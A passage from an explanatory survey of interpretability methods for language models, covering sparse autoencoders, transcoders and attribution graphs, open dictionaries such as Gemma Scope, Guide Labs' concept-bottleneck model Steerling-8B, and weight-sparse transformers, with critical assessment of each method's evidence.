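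Matryoshka training addresses a different fault, called absorption. Suppose one latent stands for Arabic script and another for a particular Arabic word, and their directions are at right angles. Whenever the word appears, both should be active, say at strength 1 each, which gives an L1 penalty of 2λ. A single latent pointing halfway between them can produce the same activation at a strength of about 1.41, which lowers the penalty to 1.41λ. A penalty on the number of active latents would also be lower. The word's latent therefore absorbs the general property, and the Arabic-script latent does not activate when the word appears.

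Matryoshka training makes the autoencoder rebuild each activation several times, first with only a small group of latents from the start of the list, then with increasingly large groups. The small group has too few latents to have one for every word, so the general latents have to cover all the cases. McDougall and colleagues found that latents early in the list were active much more often than later ones, as expected if they represent broader properties.

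All these variants train on reconstruction, but a small error in an activation can have a large effect on the model's output. McDougall and colleagues therefore briefly trained some of their autoencoders further, using a loss that combined the squared error with the KL divergence. The KL divergence measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change when the rebuilt activation replaces the original.

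### Labelling the latents

Training produces numbered latents without names. To label one, a researcher or a language model reads passages in which it is active and proposes a description. Bricken and colleagues' earlier SoLU ratings had relied on each neuron's strongest responses. To avoid that weakness, they divided each latent's range of activation strengths into 11 equal intervals and took examples from every interval.

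One of the researchers then scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. He scored each interval out of 14, giving more points for a confident and specific description that fitted both the passages and the tokens that the latent or neuron made more likely. The median interval from a latent scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The difference is large, but it rests on the judgement of one person, who belonged to the team that developed the method.

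To cover more latents, the team automated the procedure with Anthropic's language model Claude. Claude wrote a description of each latent from example passages, then used only that description to predict the latent's strength on 540 new tokens. The predictions matched the true strengths significantly better for latents than for neurons. Claude also predicted which tokens a latent or neuron would make more likely. It was right 74 percent of the time for latents and 58 percent for neurons, where chance was 50 percent.

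McDougall and colleagues used a simpler test for Google's dictionaries. A language model writes a description of a latent from passages where it is active and passages where it isn't, then uses the description to sort new passages into the two groups. Latents that were active more often scored slightly lower.

A description scores well if it predicts when a latent is active, but some latents might reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model learned. To check this, Bricken and colleagues trained a dictionary on a copy of their transformer with randomly shuffled weights. Many of the dictionary's latents responded to a single token, and the team could make little sense of the rest. Later researchers found that automated scores can be similar for trained and randomised networks, which makes the scores weaker evidence that latents reflect what a model learned.

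### Testing the labels by intervention

If a label is right, changing the latent should change the model's output in a way that fits it. Researchers can remove a latent's contribution by subtracting its strength times its direction from the activation:

x′ = x − fᵢdᵢ

The rest of the model then runs on x′. Because x′ is computed from the original activation, it keeps the reconstruction error. Removing the latent from x̂ instead would also remove everything the autoencoder failed to rebuild, and Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that the measured effect would then combine both changes.

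Mistakes in the dictionary carry over to interventions that use it. In the example with red and green, the green latent has a strength of 0.5 although green is present at strength 1, so subtracting the latent's contribution removes only half of the green.

Researchers can also fix a latent at a high value. Bricken and colleagues gave their transformer the numbers from 1 to 10, which it would normally continue with more numbers. When they set the Arabic-script latent to the highest value they had observed, the model produced Arabic script instead.

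This latent was one of the clearest the team found. When it was barely active, 25 percent of the tokens were in Arabic script, and when its strength was above 5, 98 percent were. Its direction was spread over many neurons, 27 of which had a weight of at least 0.1. The team chose it, along with latents for Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols), partly because a program can recognise these kinds of text. They acknowledged that this made the examples unrepresentative.

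The team also trained a second transformer on the same data from a different random start, and trained a separate dictionary for it. For each latent in the first dictionary, they found the latent in the second with the most similar activity. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the neurons of the two models. This suggests that much of a dictionary isn't specific to one training run, though the two models had the same design and training data.

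They also measured how much of the layer's contribution the dictionary preserved. Replacing the layer's activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 4,096 latents raised the loss 21 percent as much as setting the activations to zero. They described this as recovering 79 percent of the layer's contribution. The largest dictionary, with 131,072 latents, recovered 94.5 percent.

These percentages include every latent's contribution, whether or not anyone understands the latent. A stricter test would replace each latent's strength with the value a language model predicts from its label. Bricken and colleagues estimated that doing this for 100,000 latents on a single 4,096-token passage would cost $12,500 to $25,000 at 2023 prices, and they didn't attempt it.

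### When latents split

Bricken and colleagues found that broad latents in their smaller dictionaries split into narrower latents in the larger ones, a pattern they called feature splitting. For example, the dictionary with 512 latents had one latent for base64, while the dictionary with 4,096 had three: one responded mainly to letters, one to digits and one to base64 that encodes ordinary text.

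The split between letters and digits reflects a difference in what the model predicts. The tokenizer normally joins neighbouring digits into one token, so after a single-digit token in a base64 string, the next token is unlikely to begin with a digit. The digit latent therefore raises the probability of digits much less than the letter latent does. The researchers had not thought to look for this distinction.

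Other cases are harder to interpret. One of the larger dictionaries had more than a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. The L1 penalty may be responsible, since using one latent for "the" in physics is sparser than using two, one for "the" and one for physics. Bricken and colleagues thought the model probably also makes the distinction to some extent. A separate representation for "the" in physics can improve the prediction of the next word more than adding the two general features would.

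One conjecture is that a model has a fixed set of true features, many of them in tight clusters, and that a small dictionary represents each cluster with one latent. A larger dictionary would then show more detail, like a larger map, and researchers wouldn't need to know the exact number of features in advance. But some features may form continuous families, in which case there would be no correct number and latents could keep splitting indefinitely as the dictionary grows.

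### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

A one-layer transformer suits this method because each latent affects the output almost directly. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) developed a similar method in parallel and applied it to deeper models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They used Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, open models with 70 million and 410 million parameters, and trained autoencoders on the residual stream as well as on MLPs. Their encoder was the transpose of their decoder, as in the colour example.

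*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models* reports a significant improvement in interpretability under an automatic labelling procedure from OpenAI. The researchers also replaced latents while the model identified which of two people a sentence referred to, as in "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Two teams obtained similar results on different models, so the first result is less likely to be a peculiarity of Anthropic's small transformer.

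In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained dictionaries with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model. One latent responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers fixed it at ten times its highest observed value, the model described itself as the bridge. For 24 hours, Anthropic let the public talk to *Golden Gate Claude*, a version with this latent turned up.

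The demonstration showed that a latent from a large commercial model could change the model's behaviour in a way that fitted the latent's label, but it was weaker evidence that the label was accurate. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objected that the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge when the latent is active, and that naming latents after their strongest examples gives a false sense of security. In the same year, researchers at OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4, so size alone was no longer an obstacle to using the method on commercial models.

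### Transcoders

A list of labelled latents describes what is present at one point in a model. To explain a behaviour, researchers also need to know how latents at one point produce those at the next. This is difficult with sparse autoencoders when an MLP lies between the two points, because the effect of an earlier latent passes through all the MLP's neurons, and each neuron's response depends on everything else present.

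A transcoder replaces the MLP itself. It has an encoder and a decoder like those of a sparse autoencoder, but it takes the MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output:

f = σ(Ex + b)

ŷ = Df + c

Here x is the input to the MLP, ŷ approximates its output y, and σ is a function such as JumpReLU that leaves only a few latents active. The squared error is now ‖y − ŷ‖². Each latent's row in E is the input direction that determines when it is active, and its column in D is the output direction it adds to the residual stream.

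A transcoder has a harder task than a sparse autoencoder, because it has to reproduce a computation rather than rebuild an activation. In *Gemma Scope*, Google DeepMind's first collection of open dictionaries, Lieberum, Varma and colleagues (2024) found that transcoders increased the loss of Gemma 2 2B more than sparse autoencoders on the MLP outputs did. They suggested that transcoders might suit newer model designs less well, that JumpReLU might help autoencoders more, or that their implementation might have contained an error.

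Skip transcoders, a later version, add a term Sx, where S is a learned matrix, so that latents don't have to represent the linear parts of an MLP. McDougall and colleagues found that this gave better reconstructions at the same sparsity. In another later version, the cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads from one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A single latent can therefore represent a feature that the model spreads over several layers. With a separate transcoder for each layer, such a feature could appear as a different latent in each.

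### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph uses transcoders to trace how a model arrives at its next token for one prompt. Researchers run the prompt through the model and record which latents are active at each token. Using the values from that run, they then fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the factors by which the model rescales the residual stream. With these fixed and transcoders in place of the MLPs, the direct influence of one latent on another is linear.

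Each edge in the graph is one of these influences. For latents i and j at the same token, with i in an earlier layer and any fixed rescaling included in eⱼ,

edge from i to j = fᵢ × (eⱼ · dᵢ)

where fᵢ is the strength of latent i, dᵢ is its output direction and eⱼ is the input direction of latent j. Suppose that latent i has a strength of 3 and that eⱼ · dᵢ is 0.5. The edge is then 1.5. If two other latents contribute 1.2 and −0.4, and the offset of latent j is −0.3, its reading is 1.5 + 1.2 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 2. The edges and the offset account for the whole reading. When the latents are at different tokens, the influence passes through attention, which multiplies dᵢ by a matrix that the fixed attention pattern determines.

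The graph also includes the prompt tokens, the output, and error nodes for the part of each MLP's output that the transcoder did not reproduce. The error nodes keep the arithmetic exact, but nobody can label them. Even for a short prompt, the full graph is too large to read, so the researchers remove the latents and edges with little influence on the predicted token.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. One prompt asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". In the graph, latents for Dallas led to latents for Texas, and the word "capital" led to latents that favoured naming a capital city. Both groups then led to latents that raised the probability of "Austin". The researchers tested the path by replacing the Texas latents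 with California latents, and the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also had a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model wasn't relying only on the intermediate step through Texas.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that its attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. This is the researchers' judgement of their own work, and the published examples come from that quarter. The method also leaves out part of the computation by design. It holds the attention patterns fixed, so a graph can show what information moved from one token to another but cannot explain why the model attended to the earlier token.

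McDougall and colleagues compared kinds of transcoder on the prompt "The National Data Authority (N", where the model has to continue an abbreviation. Cross-layer transcoders needed fewer latents than per-layer transcoders to account for the same share of the influence on the output. Skip connections reduced the number further for both kinds. A graph with fewer latents is easier to read, but it may still describe the model incorrectly.

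### The scale and cost of open dictionaries

Few researchers have the resources to train dictionaries for every layer of a large model, so many rely on published ones. Google DeepMind used about 15 percent as much compute for the original Gemma Scope as for training Gemma 2 9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. Gemma Scope's successor, announced in Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), required storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much, and its dictionaries have more than a trillion parameters in total.

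Gemma Scope 2 covers all five sizes of the Gemma 3 language models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both their original and chat versions. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, every layer has sparse autoencoders for the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output, as well as transcoders. These dictionaries come in two sizes, with about 16,000 and 262,000 latents. Four layers in each model have a wider range of sizes, including residual-stream dictionaries with about a million latents. McDougall and colleagues made the dictionaries for the chat versions by further training those for the original models on the chat models' own replies.

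Cross-layer transcoders are available only for the two smallest models. Their latents can write to every later layer, so the decoder needs a set of weights for each pair of layers, and the parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues reduced the training time by initializing the transcoders from trained single-layer dictionaries. Simply joining the dictionaries produced many duplicate latents, so they skipped latents that resembled one already taken from an earlier layer.

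Building attribution graphs with large dictionaries can also take a lot of computation, so the announcement suggests that researchers may prefer transcoders with 16,000 latents to those with 262,000. Open transcoders also exist for other model families. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) lists sets for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen 3 models, along with cross-layer transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B.

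Google DeepMind's interpretability team released Gemma Scope 2 after making fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The team still hoped other researchers would find the dictionaries useful, particularly for tracing circuits and investigating strange behaviour in chat models.

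## The argument for training interpretability in, and models built on named concepts

Researchers who favour built-in interpretability argue that an explanation added after training can be wrong without anyone noticing, and that developers should train models to use parts people understand. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made this case for models that inform decisions about people's health or liberty. Guide Labs has since made the same argument for language models and trained one, Steerling-8B, around more than 33,000 named concepts.

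### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

In this debate, a black box is a predictive model whose calculations are too complicated for people to follow, or whose owner keeps them secret. By 2018, hospitals and courts were using black boxes, and many people hoped that explanation methods would solve the resulting problems. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that explaining black boxes would probably perpetuate bad practice and could lead to catastrophic harm, and that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead.

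*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) bases the argument on the harm a mistake can do. Machine learning developed around low-stakes tasks, such as recognising handwriting and placing online advertisements. In a high-stakes decision, even one error may be too many. During the California wildfires of 2018, for example, Google replaced the US Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model, so the public could not check how the model calculated its figures.

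*The Secrets of Machine Learning* recommends aiming for an interpretable model as accurate as the black box, so the argument doesn't require giving up accuracy. It complains that most people never try to build such a model, and it doubts that high-stakes decisions ever require a black box. The argument depends on an accurate interpretable model being possible for the task, which is much less obvious for language than for a decision based on a few measurements.

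The traditional interpretable models show why. Gao and colleagues describe the generalised additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each input:

F(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

An additive model shows what each input contributed to its output, but one input can't change the effect of another. Suppose the model has to score "good" as +1, "bad" as −1, "not good" as −1 and "not bad" as +1. The word "not" would have to contribute −2 beside "good" and +2 beside "bad", but it can have only one value. Adding a term for every pair of words solves this example, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the vocabulary, and meaning often depends on more than two words. Guide Labs therefore keeps a large neural network and makes only its final step additive.

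### What training for prediction leaves out

Guide Labs argues that a model trained only to predict has no reason to contain the structures that post hoc methods look for. Nothing in the training objective rewards the model for dividing its activations into meaningful units or for responding sensibly when part of the input is missing. The company applies this criticism to several methods:

- A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, shows that they contain some piece of information, but the model may never use it.
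- A sparse autoencoder may rebuild activations from directions that play no part in the model's computation. The company also cites experiments in which random dictionaries matched trained ones on some tests.
- Gradients measure how the output responds to a tiny change in the input, while people usually want to know the effect of removing a word altogether.
- Methods that do remove a word have to put something in its place, and the model may never have seen the replacement during training.
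- The reasoning that a model writes out may differ from the computation that produced its answer.

These arguments concern whether the methods are guaranteed to work, and Guide Labs accepts that each can work in principle. Useful structure can also appear without anyone training for it, as the pentagon of features did in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. If researchers don't know whether a model has the structure that a method assumes, they have to test each explanation, as Bricken and colleagues did when they removed the Arabic-script latent. Guide Labs goes further and attributes the failures to how the model was trained rather than to particular methods, which would mean that better dictionaries could not solve the problem. But a model trained without a reward for readable structure may still develop it, so it doesn't follow that every dictionary will fail.

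### Many models with the same accuracy

A correct explanation describes only one of the models that training could have produced. The Rashomon set is the set of models that perform almost as well as the best one. It is named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, always have the same value in the data. One model computes 3x₁ − x₂ and another computes −x₁ + 3x₂. When both inputs are 1, both models give 2. In the first model, x₁ contributes +3 and x₂ contributes −1, while in the second these contributions are reversed. Each explanation is right about its own model. Guide Labs cites Brunet and colleagues, who found real cases in which models of nearly identical accuracy gave the same feature opposite signs.

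How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. A hospital that wants to know why its model rated a patient as low risk only needs to explain that model, so it doesn't matter that another training run might have produced a different one. Differences between training runs are a serious problem for someone who treats the explanation as a discovery about disease, or who expects a correction to keep working after the developer retrains the model.

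Guide Labs responds by fixing the list of concepts and the formula for their contributions before training, so that every training run uses the same vocabulary. Concept number 500 is then meant to be the same concept in any two models, whereas Bricken and colleagues had to match latents by their activity before they could compare two models' dictionaries. The contributions can still differ, because different runs learn different parameters. If x₁ and x₂ were both named concepts, the two models in the example would still give those concepts different contributions.

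The existence of many equally accurate models also supports building interpretability in. If these models are numerous and varied, they may include some that people can understand, and a constraint during training might select one of those with little loss of accuracy.

### Five conditions for an explanation

Guide Labs turns its criticism into a definition. It calls a model inherently interpretable, for a particular kind of question, if the training procedure produces models that meet five conditions:

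- Nativeness: the variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
- Agreement: the explanation correctly predicts, within a chosen tolerance, how the output will change when someone intervenes on the model.
- Validity: training has prepared the model for the interventions that the explanation relies on.
- Interpretation: the description of each variable accurately says what that variable represents.
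- Coverage: the variables account for at least a chosen share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the remainder.

Agreement has a formula:

|Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ

Here ℓ is a logit, the score a model gives a token before converting all the scores into probabilities. Δℓ is the change researchers observe when they intervene, Δ̂ℓ is the change the explanation predicted, and ξ is the tolerance. If the explanation predicts a fall of 2 and the logit falls by 1.9, the explanation passes at a tolerance of 0.2 and fails at 0.05.

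Agreement is the only condition that Guide Labs explicitly says sparse autoencoders violate. It argues that a direction can help rebuild an activation without having a corresponding causal role. It also says that latents have no structural relationship to the model's path to a prediction, which bears on nativeness, and that nothing forces a direction found in activations to mean anything to a person, which bears on interpretation.

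This verdict is too broad to apply to all sparse autoencoders, because some latents may pass the test while others fail. Researchers can test a latent by predicting the effect of changing it, making the change, and comparing the result with the prediction. The condition is useful because it specifies what they should measure.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

Steerling-8B adapts an older design for classifiers, the concept bottleneck, which Koh and colleagues formalised in 2020. The model first estimates a set of concepts from the input and then predicts the answer from those estimates alone:

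x → c → y

A classifier for news articles might score how much an article is about sport, business and politics, then use those three scores to choose a newspaper section. If it scores an article about a football club's accounts as mainly sport, an editor can correct the scores and the model will choose again.

Gao and colleagues note that this design often reduces accuracy, because the bottleneck can discard information that isn't on the list. An article about a new telescope would score close to zero on all three concepts, so the classifier would have little information about it. Hybrid designs therefore add a side channel of unlabelled numbers. This recovers accuracy, but the model may rely on the side channel instead of the concepts, so designers add training terms to discourage this. CB-LLM, a hybrid design for language models, also trains its side channel to exclude information about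 the named concepts.

Concept leakage is a different problem, which occurs when a concept's number carries information that its name doesn't mention. Guide Labs gives the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. The variable might be 0.9 for men's sport and 0.8 for women's. Both values indicate sport, but the rest of the model can use the difference. The explanation would still correctly predict what happens when someone changes the variable, so it would satisfy agreement but fail interpretation. Training can encourage leakage if the prediction depends on the model's own concept estimates, because encoding extra useful information in them lowers the loss.

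### How Atlas labels the training text

A bottleneck for general text needs labels for nearly every subject that people write about. Guide Labs found that existing lists were too narrow, consisted of single words, or came from sparse autoencoders and might not mean anything to people. It built its own list with an automated system called Atlas, which works in three stages:

1. Atlas splits a sample of 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, typically of about 150 tokens, or about 256 for mathematics and code. A language model tags each chunk with its subject, purpose, style and minor details. This produced about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct.
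2. Atlas groups tags with similar meanings, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog", into 80,000 clusters. It removes about 17,000 incoherent clusters, has a language model name the others, and merges near-duplicates.
3. A smaller model learns to predict the concepts in a chunk from 2.3 million examples. It then labels the full training text, about 11 billion chunks.

The final vocabulary has 33,732 labels. About 33,600 describe content, and the others cover tone, references to demographic groups and a few categories relevant to AI alignment.

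The labels are noisy. Guide Labs had a language model rate how strongly each assigned concept was present in its chunk, from 1 for absent to 5 for central. The average rating was 3.50 for concepts derived from the original tags and 2.94 for those the smaller model predicted on new chunks. Steerling learned from the predicted labels.

The company also tested whether people recognised the concepts. For each of 100 concepts, it listed the words w with the highest lift:

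lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

A word that makes up 0.1 percent of all text but 2 percent of the text labelled with a concept has a lift of 20. Nine people saw these lists without the concept names. They found a recognisable concept in 55 percent of cases, judged 17 percent incoherent and considered the rest borderline. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, people rated the fit of Atlas's names at 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people at 3.50, and names of similar but incorrect concepts at 2.72 or less. The names therefore describe the labelled text reasonably well, but this study did not test whether the corresponding parts of Steerling have the same meanings.

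### Splitting a logit into concepts

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model with about 8 billion parameters. During training, it learns to fill in tokens hidden behind a mask. It generates text one block of 64 tokens at a time and can fill the positions within a block in any order. Guide Labs chose this design partly to meet the validity condition. To test how much a word mattered, someone can replace it with the mask, which the model has learned to treat as missing information.

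Most of the network is an ordinary transformer. At each position it produces a list of 4,096 numbers, h, which a standard model would convert directly into logits. Steerling splits h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

- k̂ is the named part. Each named concept has a learned direction Kᵢ and a strength kᵢ between 0 and 1, and k̂ is the sum of the directions multiplied by their strengths.
- û is the unnamed part. The model builds it in the same way from 101,196 further concepts, which it learns without labels.
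- ε is the residual, whatever remains after subtracting k̂ and û from h.

The model calculates the logit of token y by multiplying h with a list of weights for that token, W_y, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the products. This operation can be applied to each part separately, so the logit splits in the same way:

ℓ_y = Σᵢ kᵢ(Kᵢ · W_y) + û · W_y + ε · W_y

Each term in the sum over i is the contribution of one named concept. The unnamed part also divides into separate contributions. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute at each position.

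For example, suppose the text is "The goalkeeper saved the" and we compare the logits for "penalty" and "file". The numbers here are invented.

| Part | Strength | Contribution to "penalty" | Contribution to "file" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football (named) | 0.9 | 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 | 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9 |
| Computer files (named) | 0.1 | 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1 | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 |
| Unnamed concepts | | 0.8 | 0.6 |
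| Residual | | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Logit | | 5.0 | 0.5 |

The logits differ by 4.5, which makes "penalty" about 90 times as likely as "file" (e^4.5 ≈ 90). The football concept accounts for all of that difference. If we set its strength to zero and leave everything else unchanged, the logit of "penalty" falls by 3.6 and that of "file" rises by 0.9, leaving both at 1.4 and the two words equally likely. The table predicts this result exactly, as agreement requires.

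However, this exactness comes from defining ε as whatever the concepts leave over, so the parts would add up to the right logit even if the concept directions were random. A sparse autoencoder trained on h would also give an exact sum if researchers kept its reconstruction error as the residual. Steerling's advantage has to come from training, which must make the strengths match the concept names and make the model rely more on the concepts than on the residual.

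### Training the concept layer

Guide Labs adds three terms to the usual language-modelling loss. The concept loss compares the model's strengths with the Atlas labels. Since a label applies to a chunk and not to particular tokens, the model combines the strengths at the masked tokens into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

Strengths of 0.5 and 0.8 at two tokens give 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9. The reconstruction loss trains the unnamed part to match what remains of h after subtracting the correctly labelled concepts. The independence loss penalises correlation between the named and unnamed parts, so that they don't represent the same information.

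Two other measures influence which parts the model uses. The training procedure randomly removes the residual, which discourages the model from depending on it. To limit leakage, the procedure also replaces the model's concept strengths with the Atlas labels, at every step early on and about half the time for most of the main training run. While the labels are in place, the strengths can't carry extra information. A later stage phases out the replacement, because nobody will supply correct labels when the model is in use. From then on, the language-modelling loss can again reward leakage, and only the concept loss counteracts it.

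The design gives each concept its own direction, so there is no need to search for the directions. Guide Labs says this sidesteps superposition, but the directions still overlap, because about 135,000 of them share a space of 4,096 dimensions. Neurons in earlier layers can also be as polysemantic as those of any other transformer. The design doesn't require readable neurons, so it avoids the objection of Bricken and colleagues that training on cross-entropy favours polysemantic ones.

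### Steering with a named concept

To steer Steerling towards a concept, the user adds that concept's direction to the model's activations at the masked positions, in a chosen layer and every later one. Anthropic's researchers steered Claude with the Golden Gate Bridge latent in a similar way, but they first had to estimate a direction from activations, whereas Steerling's directions are parameters of the model.

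To suppress a concept, Guide Labs pushes the activations in the opposite direction and lowers the logits of tokens associated with the concept. In the football example, subtracting the concept's entire contribution lowered "penalty" but raised "file", because the football direction had been lowering the logit of "file". When the company did the same with a concept for academic and commercial publishing, it promoted unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints". Steerling therefore subtracts only positive contributions, which would lower "penalty" and leave "file" unchanged.

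Steering was unreliable even though the directions were built in. After the main training run, Guide Labs tested 72 concepts and had a language model score the output from 0 to 2 for both the presence of the concept and quality. Steering expressed the concepts more strongly than asking for them in the prompt (1.07 against 0.91), but the quality was much worse (0.97 against 1.59). About a third of the concepts never became active in the concept layer, however strongly the researchers added their directions. Guide Labs concluded that the model had never encountered such additions and had not learned to respond to them. Steering had therefore failed the validity condition as the company defined it.

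The company then added short training phases in which it injected concept directions and rewarded the model for activating the concept and choosing related words. In the finished base model, the combined score for concept and quality rose from 1.02 to 1.15, about what prompting had achieved before the extra training. The logit equation doesn't predict the effect of this steering, because the added direction passes through ordinary transformer layers before it reaches the concept layer.

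### The cost in performance

To test whether the concept layer makes models worse, Guide Labs trained ordinary next-token predictors and diffusion models, each with and without the layer. The models ranged from about 10 million to 5 billion parameters, not counting the concept layer. For each of the four families, the company estimated how the lowest achievable loss falls as compute increases.

With each tenfold increase in compute, the fitted loss for next-token predictors fell by about 13 percent without the concept layer and by 15 percent with it. For diffusion models, the figures were 11 and 15 percent. The company concludes that the layer causes a small, fixed shift in how performance scales, rather than a penalty that grows with model size.

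The results fit that conclusion but support it less firmly than the summary suggests. The faster improvement is probably partly due to the small models starting at a disadvantage. Every model has the same number of concepts, so the concept layer makes up about 89 percent of the parameters in the smallest models and 4 percent in Steerling. Guide Labs acknowledges that this raises the small models' loss and makes the trend look steeper.

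The company also says the comparisons span three orders of magnitude of compute, but the budgets it lists for them run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to about 3 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, a factor of about 50. Steerling used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of them. The company used the small models to predict a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, and the actual loss was 2.72. That prediction is fairly accurate for a model with the concept layer, but measuring how much the layer worsens performance at this size would require an otherwise identical model without it.

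For Steerling itself, Guide Labs instead makes a comparison with six open models of similar size from other developers, which used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. These are the average scores on seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics:

| Model | Average score (percent) |
|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 |
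| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 |

Steerling is about 11 percent below the average of the other six models, in line with the company's claim of roughly 10 percent, and almost 16 points behind the best. The gap is wider among versions trained to follow instructions. On a different set of six benchmarks, Steerling averaged 33.6 percent and the five comparison models averaged 45.4 percent.

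This comparison can't isolate the effect of the concept layer because the models differ in training data and compute, and most of them aren't diffusion models. Guide Labs blames some of Steerling's early weaknesses on a schedule that masked too many tokens and a shortage of mathematics and code in the training data. Further training on better data raised its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 14 to 44 percent.

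The company also reports that interpretability improved with scale. In its smaller models, more compute led to more accurate concept predictions, less correlation between the named and unnamed parts, and a smaller role for the residual. The directions also matched their names more closely. The company measured this by having a language model rate how well the tokens that each direction promoted most fitted the concept's name. Steerling scored 3.77 out of 5, where 3 meant a partial match and 4 a mostly good one. However, the independence loss rose sharply late in Steerling's main training run. It fell during the next stage and then nearly doubled when the company trained the model to follow instructions, so the separation between named and unnamed concepts can weaken with further training.

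All of these results are the company's own, and it designed the interpretability measures as well as the model.

### What the concept layer leaves unexplained

The logit equation explains only the last step of the computation. It can show that the football concept favoured "penalty", but not how the earlier layers recognised that the sentence was about football. Guide Labs says it doesn't claim to make the whole model understandable. This limitation matters most when an answer takes several steps. If a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a concept layer might show that the concepts for Texas and state capitals both favoured "Austin", but unlike Claude's attribution graph, it could not show whether the model had first worked out the state.

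Much of a prediction may also come from parts without names. Guide Labs reports that concepts account for about 88 percent of the total size of the contributions in the finished base model, and the residual for the rest, but the 88 percent includes both named and unnamed concepts. In the football example, concepts account for 86 percent of the contributions to "penalty" by the same calculation, and named concepts for only 70 percent. There are three times as many unnamed concepts as named ones, and researchers have to interpret them after training, as they do with the latents of a sparse autoencoder.

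Removing the residual entirely would have raised the figure to 100 percent, but when the company tried this on a smaller model, performance suffered too much. This may be partly because, to save memory, the company confined all the unnamed directions to a 256-dimensional part of the 4,096-dimensional space, so they can't represent everything the named concepts miss.

Leakage is hard to rule out with the measures that Guide Labs reports. The independence loss measures overlap between the named and unnamed parts, so it wouldn't reveal a "sports" variable that also encodes gender if the unnamed part contains no information about gender. The test of concept names uses only the tokens that a direction promotes most, so it can miss a weaker second meaning. Labelling neurons by their strongest responses had the same weakness.

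Atlas derived the list of concepts from millions of documents, so it is broader than one people could write by hand. But Atlas labels what a passage is about, and a model may need variables that don't correspond to any topic. For example, a concept for text about deception differs from a variable that indicates whether the model itself is deceiving someone. Guide Labs acknowledges that its concepts mostly describe the content of documents, and expects later lists to grow and adapt. In Steerling, a feature connected with an unanticipated danger could be among the unnamed concepts, in the residual, or inside a concept with a harmless name, and researchers would have to look for it after training.

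## Models trained with few connections, and the cost in performance

Steerling's concept layer leaves the earlier layers of the network unexplained. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI worked on those earlier layers in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small language models in which nearly every weight is zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections and a researcher can follow them one by one. For a few simple tasks, they could draw the whole mechanism. But these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability.

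### Limiting connections instead of activity

SoLU and the one-hot models tried to make neurons readable by limiting how many are active together, whereas weight sparsity limits how many are connected. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a short post by one of the OpenAI authors, explains the distinction. With sparse activations, each feature is active only occasionally, but it may still be connected to thousands of others. With sparse weights, a typical feature has no connection to most of the others, not even a tiny interfering weight.

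Sparse weights also change the incentive for polysemantic neurons, which made the one-hot models fail. Bricken and colleagues calculated that polysemantic neurons perform better when there are too few neurons for the features. A developer who fixes the number of nonzero weights can widen the layers without adding connections, so neurons become plentiful while connections stay scarce. A neuron that handles both Korean text and academic citations probably needs separate connections for each, so sharing the neuron saves little and adds interference.

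### How the training works

The models are transformers similar to GPT-2, most of them with 8 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, which the paper calls channels. They learned from Python code that OpenAI's own models had written. After every step of the optimiser, the training procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero. If the rule allows two weights out of five, then

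(0.9, −0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.05) becomes (0.9, −0.5, 0, 0, 0)

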